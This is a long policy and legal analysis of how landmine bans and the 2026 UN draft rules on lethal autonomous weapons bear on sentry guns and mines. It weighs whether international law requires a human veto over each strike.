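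Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres worldwide in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's summary of findings by the monitoring project Mine Action Review. Members of the treaty accounted for 95 per cent of the cleared land. Their legal duty to clear mines and foreign money probably both helped. Ukraine's government thinks about 132,000 square kilometres of its territory may be contaminated, roughly 800 times the area cleared worldwide in 2025. Surveys will probably show that much of this land is safe, but surveying also takes years.

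Nearly all members have obeyed the ban on use. The 2026 Monitor found new use by the armed forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Of these five states, only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. Armed groups also laid mines in 12 countries, and mines were laid on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, though it is unclear by whom.

This record is impressive, but many members had no strong reason to break their promise, because nobody was about to invade them.

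### The withdrawals and Ukraine's attempted suspension

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty, the first states to do so. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. The five governments cited the "security situation in our region", meaning mainly the threat from Russia, which never joined. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, so the treaty still has 162 members.

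The five states could already lay anti-vehicle mines and use Claymores that soldiers fire by hand. Withdrawal mainly gives them anti-personnel mines that nobody has to watch or fire. A small army with a long border has a clear reason to want these, because soldiers who guard one stretch can't fight on another. Hand-fired Claymores are useless without soldiers there to fire them, and attackers on foot can walk past anti-vehicle mines or dig them up. But the states would be laying the mines on their own territory, and their citizens would have to live with any that remained.

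All five still belong to *Amended Protocol II*, so they will have to guard their anti-personnel minefields or use mines with timers. If they comply, their minefields should be much less deadly than those of the 1980s and 1990s. But the protocol lets them stop guarding land that an enemy overruns, and they are preparing for a Russian invasion.

In July 2025, Ukraine moved to suspend the treaty's operation for the duration of the war while remaining a member. It could not simply withdraw, because under the treaty a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains a member until the war ends. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia has used anti-personnel mines "extensively" since 2014, and that its mass use of them since 2022 has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

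That grievance is real, but the legal case for suspension is weak. Members promise never to use these mines "under any circumstances", which must include being invaded, and the treaty has no procedure for suspension. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls the attempt to suspend it unlawful. Canada and the UN also say the treaty does not allow suspension, according to Global Rift. Mine Action Review (2025) describes both the attempt and Ukraine's use of anti-personnel mines as grave breaches.

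The United States helped to supply those mines. Human Rights Watch records that campaigners at the treaty's 2024 review conference in Cambodia demonstrated against the American decision to transfer anti-personnel mines. The United States has never joined the treaty, so it broke no promise under it, but Ukraine had promised not to acquire such mines. In December 2025, a Pentagon memo loosened American policy further by lifting the general ban on using them. The remaining treaty limits on American anti-personnel mines are mostly those of *Amended Protocol II*, which the United States has joined.

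### What the ban was aimed at

UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* reproduces the Mine Ban Convention's preamble, which begins with mines that "kill or maim hundreds of people every week", mostly civilians and especially children. It adds that mines obstruct reconstruction, keep refugees from going home and have severe consequences "for years after emplacement". The preamble also invokes the rule that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, but it does not object to machines making decisions.

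After states failed to agree on a total ban at the CCW conference in 1996, a frustrated Austrian diplomat, Werner Ehrlich, drafted one, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to none, with 10 abstentions, to call for a binding ban, as a history from the Bulgarian government records. The following year, 97 governments backed Austria's text as the basis for talks in Oslo, where 89 states adopted the treaty, according to the Swedish legal site lagen.nu.

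The final declaration of the 1996 conference deplored the effects of the "irresponsible use" of landmines, as though careful armies could use them safely. The 1997 preamble instead attributes the harm to the mines themselves. This change suggests that many of the same governments had stopped believing that fences, maps and timers would protect civilians well enough.

The treaty also forbids mines that destroy themselves within hours, so lasting harm cannot have been the whole reason for the ban. Even a short-lived mine can be set off by a child as easily as by a soldier. Campaigners also wanted a rule without exceptions, which is easier to enforce than one that depends on timers working reliably.

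An objection to machines making decisions doesn't explain the treaty's limits any better, because it would apply equally to anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't ban, and to the sensor-guided submunitions that states permitted in 2008. Indiscriminate harm doesn't fully explain why the treaty excludes anti-vehicle mines either, since they can destroy a bus many years after a war. States probably excluded them partly because they harmed fewer civilians than anti-personnel mines and armies valued them more.

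An anti-personnel mine harms civilians largely because nobody checks who is there before it explodes, so explaining the ban by civilian harm overlaps with explaining it by the lack of human control. The negotiators said they were concerned about the harm, but they defined the banned weapon as one that explodes without a human decision, and they exempted the same explosive when a soldier fires it. They did not have to decide whether a better sensor could replace the soldier, because most of the mines that worried them reacted to little more than a footstep or a pull on a wire.

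## Whether the draft UN rules cover these weapons, and what control they require

The Mine Ban Convention defines a mine by what sets it off, so its drafters did not have to decide whether a mine chooses its victims, but the drafters at the UN talks on autonomous weapons do. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a set of measures for human control and a definition that covers only weapons able to identify, select and engage a target. Neither binds any state, but they will probably be the basis for the instrument the Group is to draft in 2027 and 2028.

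### Whether a mine selects its target

The ICRC counts victim-activated mines as simple autonomous weapons, and the UN disarmament office gives mines as a common example. The United States argued in a working paper for the 2025 talks that mines are not autonomous weapons, and its own directive on autonomy already excludes them. Sari (2026) would also exclude them, because he thinks a mine reacts to whatever sets it off but does not select it.

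The dispute is about what "select" means, not about how a mine works. If selecting a target means determining which particular thing gets hit, a mine does select, since no person makes that determination. If it means comparing possible targets with a description and choosing one, a pressure mine doesn't select, because it explodes under the first thing that is heavy enough.

The Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, selects its target in both senses because it matches signals against stored signatures and no person has chosen the radar it strikes.

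The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof drew a similar line in 2015. She defined an autonomous weapon as one that, based on conclusions it derives from information it has gathered and limits people have programmed into it, "is capable of independently selecting and engaging targets". The Harpy clearly fits this definition. A pressure fuse gathers only one piece of information and hardly draws a conclusion from it. But a naval mine that compares a ship's sound with a stored signature works in roughly the same way as the Harpy, except that it stays in place.

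The line between a Harpy and a pressure mine is clear, but it is much less clear for some newer mines. The American XM204 and the new PARM have sensors that make them more like sentry guns than pressure plates. If the drafters excluded "mines" by name, they would exempt these weapons along with the simple ones.

The best practical reason to exclude mines is that other treaties already cover them. This argument holds up fairly well for anti-personnel mines, at least for states that still belong to the 1997 ban. It is a poor reason to exclude anti-vehicle mines, because *Amended Protocol II* requires so little for them and armies are now fitting them with better sensors.

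Classing a weapon as autonomous also gives little idea of how much human control it needs. A Harpy flies for hours and attacks only radars, while a pressure mine may stay live for decades and kill anyone who steps on it. A state could accept that the Harpy is autonomous and the mine is not, and still conclude that the mine is more dangerous to leave unsupervised.

### How the definition changed from 2019 to 2026

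Small changes in wording have decided how easily a mine or a sentry gun fits the Group's definition.

| Date | Wording | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 report | "identification, selection or engagement of a target" | A machine that did only one of these tasks was of interest to the Group |
| November 2024 draft | An "integrated combination" of weapons and other components | A loosely connected sensor would probably not count as part of the weapon |
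| December 2025 draft | "identify, select, and engage a target" | The machine had to do all three tasks |
| June 2026 draft | An exception for systems whose specific targets a person has chosen | Ordinary guided missiles were out |
| Adopted text, September 2026 | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | What the system is able to do decides the matter |

The change from "or" to "and" matters most for guns in approval mode. Such a gun finds and identifies people by itself but then waits for an operator, so it performs one of the three tasks but not the last, and the "and" wording excludes it. The change also helps a state that wants to exclude mines, because the state can concede that a mine engages its target but deny that it performs the other two tasks. However, the 2019 report only described what interested the Group, and nobody had agreed to treat that description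 as a definition.

An earlier version of the draft, by contrast, left out the word "identify". This made it easier for a mine to meet the definition, since a pressure fuse does not identify anything in the ordinary sense. The word was back in the text by December 2025, and the change was probably deliberate. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revised versions of the definition dated 3 and 4 September 2025, and a note from the Chair about the weapons' critical functions dated 5 September. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, adds that the delegations discussed wording from the ICRC that week.

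A HARM missile's homing could be described as identifying, selecting and engaging a target, even though its crew has already picked the radar. The June 2026 exception therefore excludes the HARM from the definition, but not the Harpy.

According to UNODA, the Chair circulated new suggestions for the definition on 31 August 2026, when the last session opened, and a revised draft of the whole report on 3 September, one day before its adoption.

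### The adopted wording

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article by Sari, reproduces the definition from paragraph 25 of the Group's report. To count as a lethal autonomous weapon system, a weapon has to meet four conditions:

- It is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".
- This combination "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target".
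- It can engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It can do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

A few hours before the adoption, the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated for the record how the Group understood the paragraph. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he explained that "is capable of" governs everything that follows it, including the way the system engages its target. The system's intended purpose and main function do not matter. The Group had considered proposals to include such criteria and had not adopted them.

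That understanding makes the definition broad. The Phalanx gun is meant to stop missiles, but that purpose does not exclude it from the definition if it can also shoot down a crewed aircraft.

In the adopted text, the exception for targets that a person has chosen extends to a "specific group of targets". The Chair also explained that the people who plan or carry out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for instance by identifying a particular enemy formation. The exception does not apply if they only name a class of targets and the system works out which members to strike. It would probably cover missiles sent against five tanks that scouts have seen in a wood, but not missiles sent to look for any tanks in the next valley.

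Sari calls the result a mixed success. One of his objections is to the phrase "operating together", which replaced the requirement that components be functionally integrated. Under the older wording, a part belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it. In his example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the battery, because the battery can fire without the data. The Chair said the new phrase meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this because networked sensors and computers can operate together for one strike and then recombine differently for the next. Combined with the word "capable", the phrase could make a great many sensors part of some weapon system, and states might have to review the legality of those sensors as if they were weapons.

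His worry is more pressing for networked weapons than for stand-alone ones such as mines, whose fuse and charge are a single object. A border gun that takes its information from cameras on several towers is a harder case, though the draft rules would cover the gun itself whether or not they covered the towers.

The definition is also provisional. The Chair called it a working characterisation, and the December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), expressly left room to exclude certain types of system later. Türkiye said before the adoption that the final version did not prejudge future understandings. States that want mines excluded therefore have another two years to argue for that.

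### Mines and sentry guns under the definition

| Weapon | Is it covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Disputed | It strikes by itself, but may not identify or select anything |
| Anti-vehicle mine that compares several sensor readings | Probably | It matches a vehicle against a target profile |
| Spider without its battle override | No | An operator fires every grenade |
| Sentry gun that has only an approval mode | No | It cannot fire without a person |
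| Sentry gun set to approval mode that also has an automatic mode | Probably | It is capable of firing without a person |
| Sentry gun in supervised or unsupervised mode | Yes | It fires unless somebody stops it, or when nobody can |
| Harpy | Yes | It finds a radar that nobody has picked |
| HARM fired at a known radar | No | The crew chose the target |

A weapon that falls under the definition becomes subject to whatever rules states attach to the definition, but is not illegal just because it falls under it.

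On the Chair's reading, the exception for a specific group of targets should not cover a mine, even one laid with a particular group in mind. Suppose scouts report a column of twelve enemy tanks, and engineers mine the only road it can take. The engineers have a particular formation in mind, which is the Chair's own example of a specific group, but the mine will strike anything that sets it off, including a thirteenth tank or a lorry that arrives first. They have described a class of targets and hoped that only one group would turn up. Any argument that a mine falls outside the definition therefore has to rest on the words "identify" and "select".

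The test of capability would cover the Super aEgis II sentry gun whatever its setting, because it has automatic modes. An army could not exempt its guns by promising not to use those modes. This is an advantage over the older wording, because outsiders usually cannot tell which mode a gun is in.

It is less clear whether a remotely operated gun counts as capable of attacking by itself if it would need only new software to do so. If it does, the definition covers nearly every modern sentry gun, including those whose makers deliberately left out automatic fire. If it does not, a state could hold the software in reserve and install it when a war starts. The second reading fits the word "is" better, but it would be sensible to add a rule that installing such software creates a new weapon for legal review. The December draft came close to this with a request that states review any modification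 that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

Supervised mode may also cause argument, since France has treated supervised weapons as outside the debate. The adopted wording gives that position little support, because an operator who watches the gun and does nothing has not intervened. The definition would therefore put the crew of a Phalanx and the operator of a supervised border gun in the same category as a soldier who has left a gun running unattended, so any difference in treatment has to come from the rules on control.

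### Control measures in the December 2025 draft

The December draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to make sure that people use these weapons in line with international law. It then gives five measures through which states should provide it:

- Armed forces operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
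- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, among other things by limiting the types of target, the time, the area and the number of strikes.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, for example through machine learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
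- The weapon works only inside a defined perimeter and against military objects.

Only the fourth measure comes close to requiring a human veto. Its "and/or" could mean that a weapon needs both an off switch and an automatic mechanism such as a timer, but the text equally allows a timer alone, in which case nobody has to be able to stop the weapon.

Even the off switch is weaker than a veto over a particular strike. If a ship's gun hits a friendly jet with its first burst and the crew then switches it off, they may well have acted "in a timely manner", depending on when the drafters think the time starts. The drafters could have required that the operator be able to deactivate the weapon before it strikes an unlawful target. That would have been close to a veto, but very hard to satisfy for a gun that shoots at missiles.

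| Measure | Old PARM on a closed road | Pressure mine beside a path, without a timer | Sentry gun in supervised mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of strikes | Met: heavy vehicles, 40 days, one road, one shot | Met for area and number; no limit on time and hardly any on targets | Depends on the crew's orders |
| No change to its own parameters | Met | Met | Depends on the software |
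| Deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or similar | Probably met by the timer | Not met | Met by the off switch |
| Perimeter, and military objects only | Probably met | Not met | Perimeter met, but the targets are people |

The old PARM is a mine with no human veto. Even if the Group decided that the December draft covered mines of this type, states could keep using them, provided that somebody had assessed the road properly.

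For weapons that scatter anti-personnel mines, existing law is stricter than the December draft. *Amended Protocol II* requires both self-destruction and self-deactivation and sets reliability figures, while the draft accepts any one mechanism and gives no figures. States that are party to the protocol would still have to obey it, but the drafters could have used it as a model for a stricter clause, since it belongs to the same treaty family.

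Read literally, the last measure, which restricts a weapon to "military objects", would bar it from attacking people, including enemy soldiers, since soldiers are not objects. That would rule out any anti-personnel mine, and any sentry gun that fires by itself at anyone in a border strip. Probably not all the delegations meant this. Some may have had in mind "military objectives", a legal term often used loosely to include soldiers, and a state that wanted to keep its sentry guns would insist on that looser reading.

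These five measures are also things that states "should" do, and the list is not exhaustive, and not all of it is compulsory. A stronger clause elsewhere in the draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require in the circumstances. That clause applies existing law to a new category of weapon and leaves open whether a person must be able to stop each strike.

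Two less prominent clauses could help operators who already have a veto. Under these clauses, states should provide interfaces that people can understand and take steps against automation bias. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had a veto, but needed better information and more doubt about the system. For guns in supervised mode, these clauses may be more useful than a second off switch.

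### What changed in the final hours

The adopted report still requires human control. The Chair presented it the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference. He said it specified how people exercise "control and human judgment" and included measures for doing so, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also mentioned measures to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life and a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's expected effects. He did not mention a power to stop individual strikes.

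Several accounts suggest that the last round of bargaining weakened the text. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, a story for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, reports that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text intensively in the final 15 hours and removed a requirement that armed forces operate the weapons in a "predictable and reliable" way. The December draft did not contain that phrase, so the Group must have added it during 2026 and then removed it.

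Yu relies on another report with anonymous sources, which is weak evidence for who did what. But Austria's delegate said something similar openly, without naming countries. The delegate told the preparatory committee that the outcome was "quite below our expectations", that important paragraphs had disappeared, and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Morales (2026) reached much the same verdict in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, written for the Spanish newspaper *Público*. The headline says that the UN has defined autonomous weapons but diluted the control over them.

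Türkiye's statement gives a better idea of how little some governments think they have accepted. Its delegate listed the conditions on which Türkiye would join the consensus:

- The text creates no new legal obligations.
- Where the text uses "must", it restates duties that a state already has, and Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I.
- References to control and human judgement set no new standard beyond the existing laws of war.
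- Nobody should read them as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.
- The weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand, including to protect itself.

The last condition refers to a particular clause of the final report, so the report seems to keep a measure on mission parameters like the one in the December draft. Türkiye also named six paragraphs that use "must", but not the one containing that measure. The omission is some reason to think that the control measures are still recommendations, although Türkiye said its list was incomplete.

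The adopted text is very unlikely to require a human veto over each strike. The December draft made deactivation one option among several, the states that wanted stronger wording were disappointed, and Türkiye could join on the understanding that a decision in advance is enough. That reading does not bind other governments, and Austria would surely describe the same paragraphs differently. The text is closer to Horowitz and Scharre's account of meaningful human control than to ICRAC's.

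Even the phrase "meaningful human control" has been softened. At the September session, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and PEACEMOMO held a side event whose title, as listed by UNODA, included the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

### A ban on weapons aimed at people

In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that states design or use to target humans directly. This was the most important proposal for sentry guns and anti-personnel mines, and it did not depend on a human veto. The ICRC also recommended restricting all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. It presented both recommendations as additions to the draft, which implies that it did not think the "military objects" measure already imposed these limits.

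The effects would be very uneven. Phalanx could still shoot at missiles, and the Harpy could still attack military radars, with no one able to veto a particular strike. A supervised sentry gun that shoots at people would be illegal even if its operator had nine minutes to stop it. It is less clear whether the Super aEgis II could stay in service in approval mode, because the ICRC's proposal covers design as well as use, and the gun's design includes automatic modes. The safest course for an owner would be to have those modes removed.

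This approach avoids the weakness of a rule based on vetoes, because an inspector can find out what a gun is built to shoot at but may not be able to tell whether an operator was alert. A drawback, as Velez-Green's argument about the Korean border shows, is that an army facing a mass attack on foot would have to approve every shot or stop using the guns when it needed them most.

The proposal also gives some governments a strong reason to contest how mines are classified. If anti-personnel mines count as autonomous weapons, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would repeat the 1997 treaty's central prohibition inside the CCW. The five European states that have left that treaty, the United States and Russia would then have to refuse the new rule, ask for an exception, or insist that a mine does not select targets, which would embarrass them far less than the other two options.

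### Votes, counts and the Review Conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly, though the published totals measure different things.

In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the Group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. By the day of the adoption a year later, more than 70 states accepted the Group's work as such a basis, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors state positions for the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Halfway through the Review Conference in November, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument, according to the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they are about three-quarters of its 128 parties. The campaign has an interest in a high count,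 but *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, also says that a majority favoured a binding agreement.

The largest number comes from the UN General Assembly. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 of the 193 members voted for a resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026. This was presumably a committee vote, since the Assembly's disarmament resolutions normally go through a committee of all members in the autumn before a final vote in December. These resolutions are recommendations, and a government can vote for one without wanting a treaty that would restrict its own weapons.

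None of these majorities could decide anything in Geneva, where the parties act by consensus. The Group had recommended that the Review Conference endorse its text and settle by consensus how the work should continue. When states responded in September, they agreed that the report was an achievement and on little else:

- *Austria* wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and said that another round of discussion without one would not resolve anything.
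- *Russia* saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods.
- *The United Kingdom* wanted a new mandate that built on the report and could command broad support, and did not say whether the result should be binding.
- *China* also asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.
- *Türkiye* had already told the Group that its work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

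Russia's position would let each government decide whether to require a human veto. One state could require an operator's approval before its sentry guns fire, while its neighbour could accept a timer and a fence as enough control. Austria's delegate warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

Human Rights Watch took the same position as Austria in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It criticized the final report for not reflecting all the progress of the previous three years, but considered the report good enough to start negotiations.

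According to Løvold, seven countries from different regions asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, then proposed 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. The Group had just spent the same total, 30 days over three years, on the non-binding text.

The conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November (Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026), but the parties only reached agreement on Saturday the 21st. They kept the two-year period in Schialer's plan but dropped its central commitment, so the instrument could still be either a binding protocol or a political declaration. The New Indian Express described countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, as reluctant to be bound.

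The drafters cannot easily decide what the rules should require without also deciding whether they will be legally binding. Governments that would accept a strict rule on sentry guns in a declaration may reject it in a treaty. The reverse is also possible, because a state that expects to be bound has more reason to insist on precise limits for its rivals. Until negotiators know whether they are writing a declaration or a treaty, they can leave the wording open with phrases such as "and/or".

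Impatient states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did over anti-personnel mines after the CCW conference of 1996 failed to agree on a ban. Russia told the preparatory committee that moving talks on autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty made outside the CCW could require a human decision before every strike on a person, because no single government could block that requirement. But the states most interested in building these weapons would probably not join, just as the United States and Russia did not join the mine ban treaty in 1997.

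## What existing weapons show about a duty of human control

Armed forces have used mines and ship guns without a human veto for decades, and governments that oppose requiring one at the UN talks can cite this as precedent. Those in favor can cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Both sides have to explain why past decisions about these weapons should determine how new ones are treated.

### Whether past use shows that no veto is needed

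The case against a duty runs like this:

1. Mines and some automatic guns strike although nobody can stop the particular strike.
2. States have long accepted these weapons.
3. The law therefore does not require a human veto.
4. New autonomous weapons therefore do not need one either.

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) defends a narrower version of this argument. Her examples include Chinese and Russian sea mines that release torpedoes at targets no person has picked. Since armed forces use such weapons "with little to no critique", she concludes that autonomous weapons as a class are not inherently unlawful. She still wants states to regulate them soon.

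In practice, the opening claim is true of guns that shoot at missiles, because their crews can seldom stop the first burst. Armies have reportedly used sentry guns with an operator who approves each shot, so the claim is not true of sentry guns used that way.

The claim about acceptance is weaker, because it depends heavily on the weapon:

| Weapon | Human veto over a particular strike | Usual target | Do states accept it? |
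|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | None | People | No: 162 states belong to the treaty that bans it |
| Anti-vehicle mine | None in most designs | Vehicles, usually with people inside | Mostly, with some limits |
| Phalanx and similar guns | Rarely in time for the first burst | Mainly missiles | Yes, with little objection |
| Sentry gun | Yes, as armies reportedly use it | People | Hard to say: few armies have had one, and buyers asked for safeguards |

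None of these weapons has all three features that a defender of unsupervised sentry guns would need in an example: it targets people, no human can veto its attacks, and it is generally accepted.

The defender can correctly reply that the mine ban binds only its members, but the practice of the roughly 35 countries outside it, out of 197, does not amount to general acceptance. Landmine Monitor counted 166 countries inside the treaty and 31 outside it in 2025. Since that count, five European countries have withdrawn and Lebanon has joined, which leaves about 35 outside.

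The defender could also drop the claim about acceptance and say that states may use any weapon that no rule forbids. Campaigners answer with the Martens Clause, an old provision under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty does. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, says autonomous weapons raise concerns under this clause. Crootof considers it inapplicable. Even if it applies, the clause is a weak basis for a requirement as specific as a veto. The Mine Ban Convention's preamble appeals to public conscience, but its drafters still thought an explicit ban was necessary.

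Armed forces' use of a weapon may be illegal even when it is widespread. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell 2025), a US Army War College paper, gives the example of submarines. Before the First World War, "cruiser rules" required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship, and to see to the crew's safety before sinking it. Germany abandoned these rules in February 1915. The United States supported them between the wars, then sank Japanese ships without warning in the Second World War. Bell says both countries violated international law.

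Crootof's argument still holds for ship guns after this comparison. Much of the world condemned Germany after a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, but hardly anyone objects when a ship shoots down a missile, and use without protest is better evidence of legality than use alone. However, one lawful use shows that a class of weapon is not inherently unlawful, but it is little evidence about whether other uses are lawful. For example, the law may permit a gun to fire without a human veto at sea but forbid the same gun from doing so in a town.

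The argument is therefore weakest where it moves from old weapons to new ones. Engineers can inspect the bend where they lay a mine. A loitering munition that hunted for tanks, with the Harpy's range of 500 kilometres and a sensor covering a strip one kilometre wide, would sweep 500 square kilometres in under three hours. Nobody could inspect all of that beforehand. If the weapon hunted for people, its targets might surrender or turn out to be civilians, unlike an incoming missile. The new weapon may compare well with a mine on duration, though, because it runs out of fuel the same day, while a mine can stay active after the war ends.

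States also attached conditions to mines, such as maps, fences and timers. Bell concludes from the history of landmines that autonomous weapons need strict limits on time and area, and reliable fail-safes. A government that cites mines as a precedent for weapons without a human veto should accept at least equivalent conditions.

Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, asks whether new weapons should have to meet a higher standard than old ones. There is a practical reason to demand more of a machine because it is new, even though doing so can look arbitrary. Bode and Huelss take this reason from the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued that a technology is easiest to control early on, when people know little about the harm it will do. By the time they know, control has become slow and expensive. Anti-personnel mines fit this pattern well, since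 states banned them only after armies had stockpiled them by the million.

### Whether the mine ban implies a duty

The opposite argument also has four steps:

1. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines.
2. They did so because people set these mines off unawares, without anyone deciding to strike them.
3. A machine that targets people by its sensors also strikes without anyone deciding to.
4. These states should therefore require a human decision before a machine strikes a person.

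About four-fifths of the world's countries have joined the landmine ban, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Bell reports that the United States has cited the need to deter a North Korean attack, Russia the cost of destroying its stocks and the lack of alternatives, and China the defence of its long borders. These are claims about military need, not arguments for leaving the decision to a machine. Still, the same needs could lead these governments to refuse a rule on sentry guns.

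The recent withdrawals are a greater difficulty, because the five countries had accepted the ban and then changed their minds. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. In UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), which records the launch of the 2025 Landmine Monitor, a speaker described the withdrawals as legal but "a retreat from the norms" of the treaty. A government that thought it wrong to let people set off mines without knowing it would have no reason to change its view because a neighbour had become more dangerous. The five seem to have treated the ban as a rule worth keeping only while they felt safe.

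Supporters can reply that frightened governments also abandon rules they still believe in. Human Rights Watch argues that a ban stigmatises a weapon even among states that never joined it. Of the about 35 countries outside the treaty, ABC News lists only four whose armed forces have recently used mines. This is weak evidence of restraint, because many of the others had no war in which to use them.

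States had several reasons for banning landmines, and the ban supports a duty of human control only if one of those reasons was that mines detonate without a human decision. Human Rights Watch calls control an "underlying principle" of the treaty, and its best evidence is that the treaty exempts mines that a soldier detonates. A Canadian official explained in 2002 that such a soldier "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision as to detonation".

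Human Rights Watch finds the same concern behind the bans on biological and chemical weapons. A 1969 UN report warned that users could control these agents only as far as they could predict the weather. This comparison gives less support to a duty of human control, because a person still decides to release the agents and the worry is where the wind will take them. That worry is a reason to forbid weapons with unpredictable effects, whether or not anyone has a veto.

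The best objection is that the treaty leaves out anti-vehicle mines, which people also set off without knowing it. Defenders of the argument can narrow the principle to weapons that target people as such. This fits the treaty much better and is close to the position of Human Rights Watch, which wants, among other things, a ban on machines that select human targets by data such as weight, heat or sound. A pressure mine uses weight and a sentry gun uses heat.

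Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. That is plausible, but a soldier killed by a shell aimed at a map reference may not die with any more dignity. The difference is that a person decided to shell that place at that moment and could have held fire.

It is harder to settle whether the reason for the ban extends to a machine that reliably tells soldiers from civilians. The treaty's wording gives some support for extending it, because members would have to give up even a mine that could recognise soldiers and ignore everyone else, since a person's presence would set it off. But a gun on a closed strip of land may harm very few civilians, and it stops being dangerous when its owner switches it off. States that cared only about harm could consistently ban the mine and keep the gun. The ban therefore gives treaty members a good reason to demand a human decision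 before a machine shoots someone, although they have not yet promised to do so, and it gives other states less reason.

As a model for drafting, the mine ban has clearer value. Its drafters took the phrase "under any circumstances" from the chemical weapons treaty, and the drafters of a new treaty could borrow from the mine ban in the same way. Human Rights Watch proposes a treaty in three parts:

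- a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force
- bans on weapons that by their nature escape such control, and on machines that select people by sensor data
- specific duties to keep control over all other weapons that select and engage targets

Crootof lists eight features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. It helps if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or does not work well, and if armies have another way to do the same job. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, earlier rules exist, the public cares, and enough states commit themselves. In 2015 she thought only public campaigning clearly favoured a complete ban on autonomous weapons.

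A ban limited to machines that target people would do better on her list. Such a ban is narrower, the mine ban is a precedent for it, and a sentry gun in approval mode can do most of the same job. But the ban would still lack the support of the strongest military powers.

### The dilemma for definitions

A third argument concludes that no definition of meaningful human control can work:

1. A definition either requires a timely veto over every strike or it does not.
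2. If it does, it condemns ship defences that almost nobody wants to ban.
3. If it does not, mines can pass.
4. Every definition therefore gives an unacceptable result.

Few people dispute that a strict standard of human control would weaken ship defences. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, points out that a defensive system may engage a threat before any human knows it exists, so requiring a human to take an active part could get people killed.

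The opening choice is easier to reject, because a definition can require a veto for some strikes and not others. Several writers grade control in this way, by target and setting. But one weapon may make both kinds of strike. A ship gun that defends against missiles might also fire at speedboats, so the rule would have to let it fire by itself at missiles but require approval for boats. That looks feasible because the two differ so much in speed. A missile flies at hundreds of metres a second, while even a very fast boat does perhaps 25. Crewed aircraft would be harder to separate from missiles by speed.

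Crootof would instead leave "meaningful human control" fairly vague but treat the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as a minimum. A state could read the phrase as adding to those rules, but not as overriding them. A mine that met a loose definition of control would still be unlawful if its use broke one of the three rules.

To show how a strict definition could do harm, she imagines a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The bomber keeps a person closer to the target, but the guided munition may put fewer soldiers and civilians at risk. She would reject outright any definition that put human control ahead of their safety.

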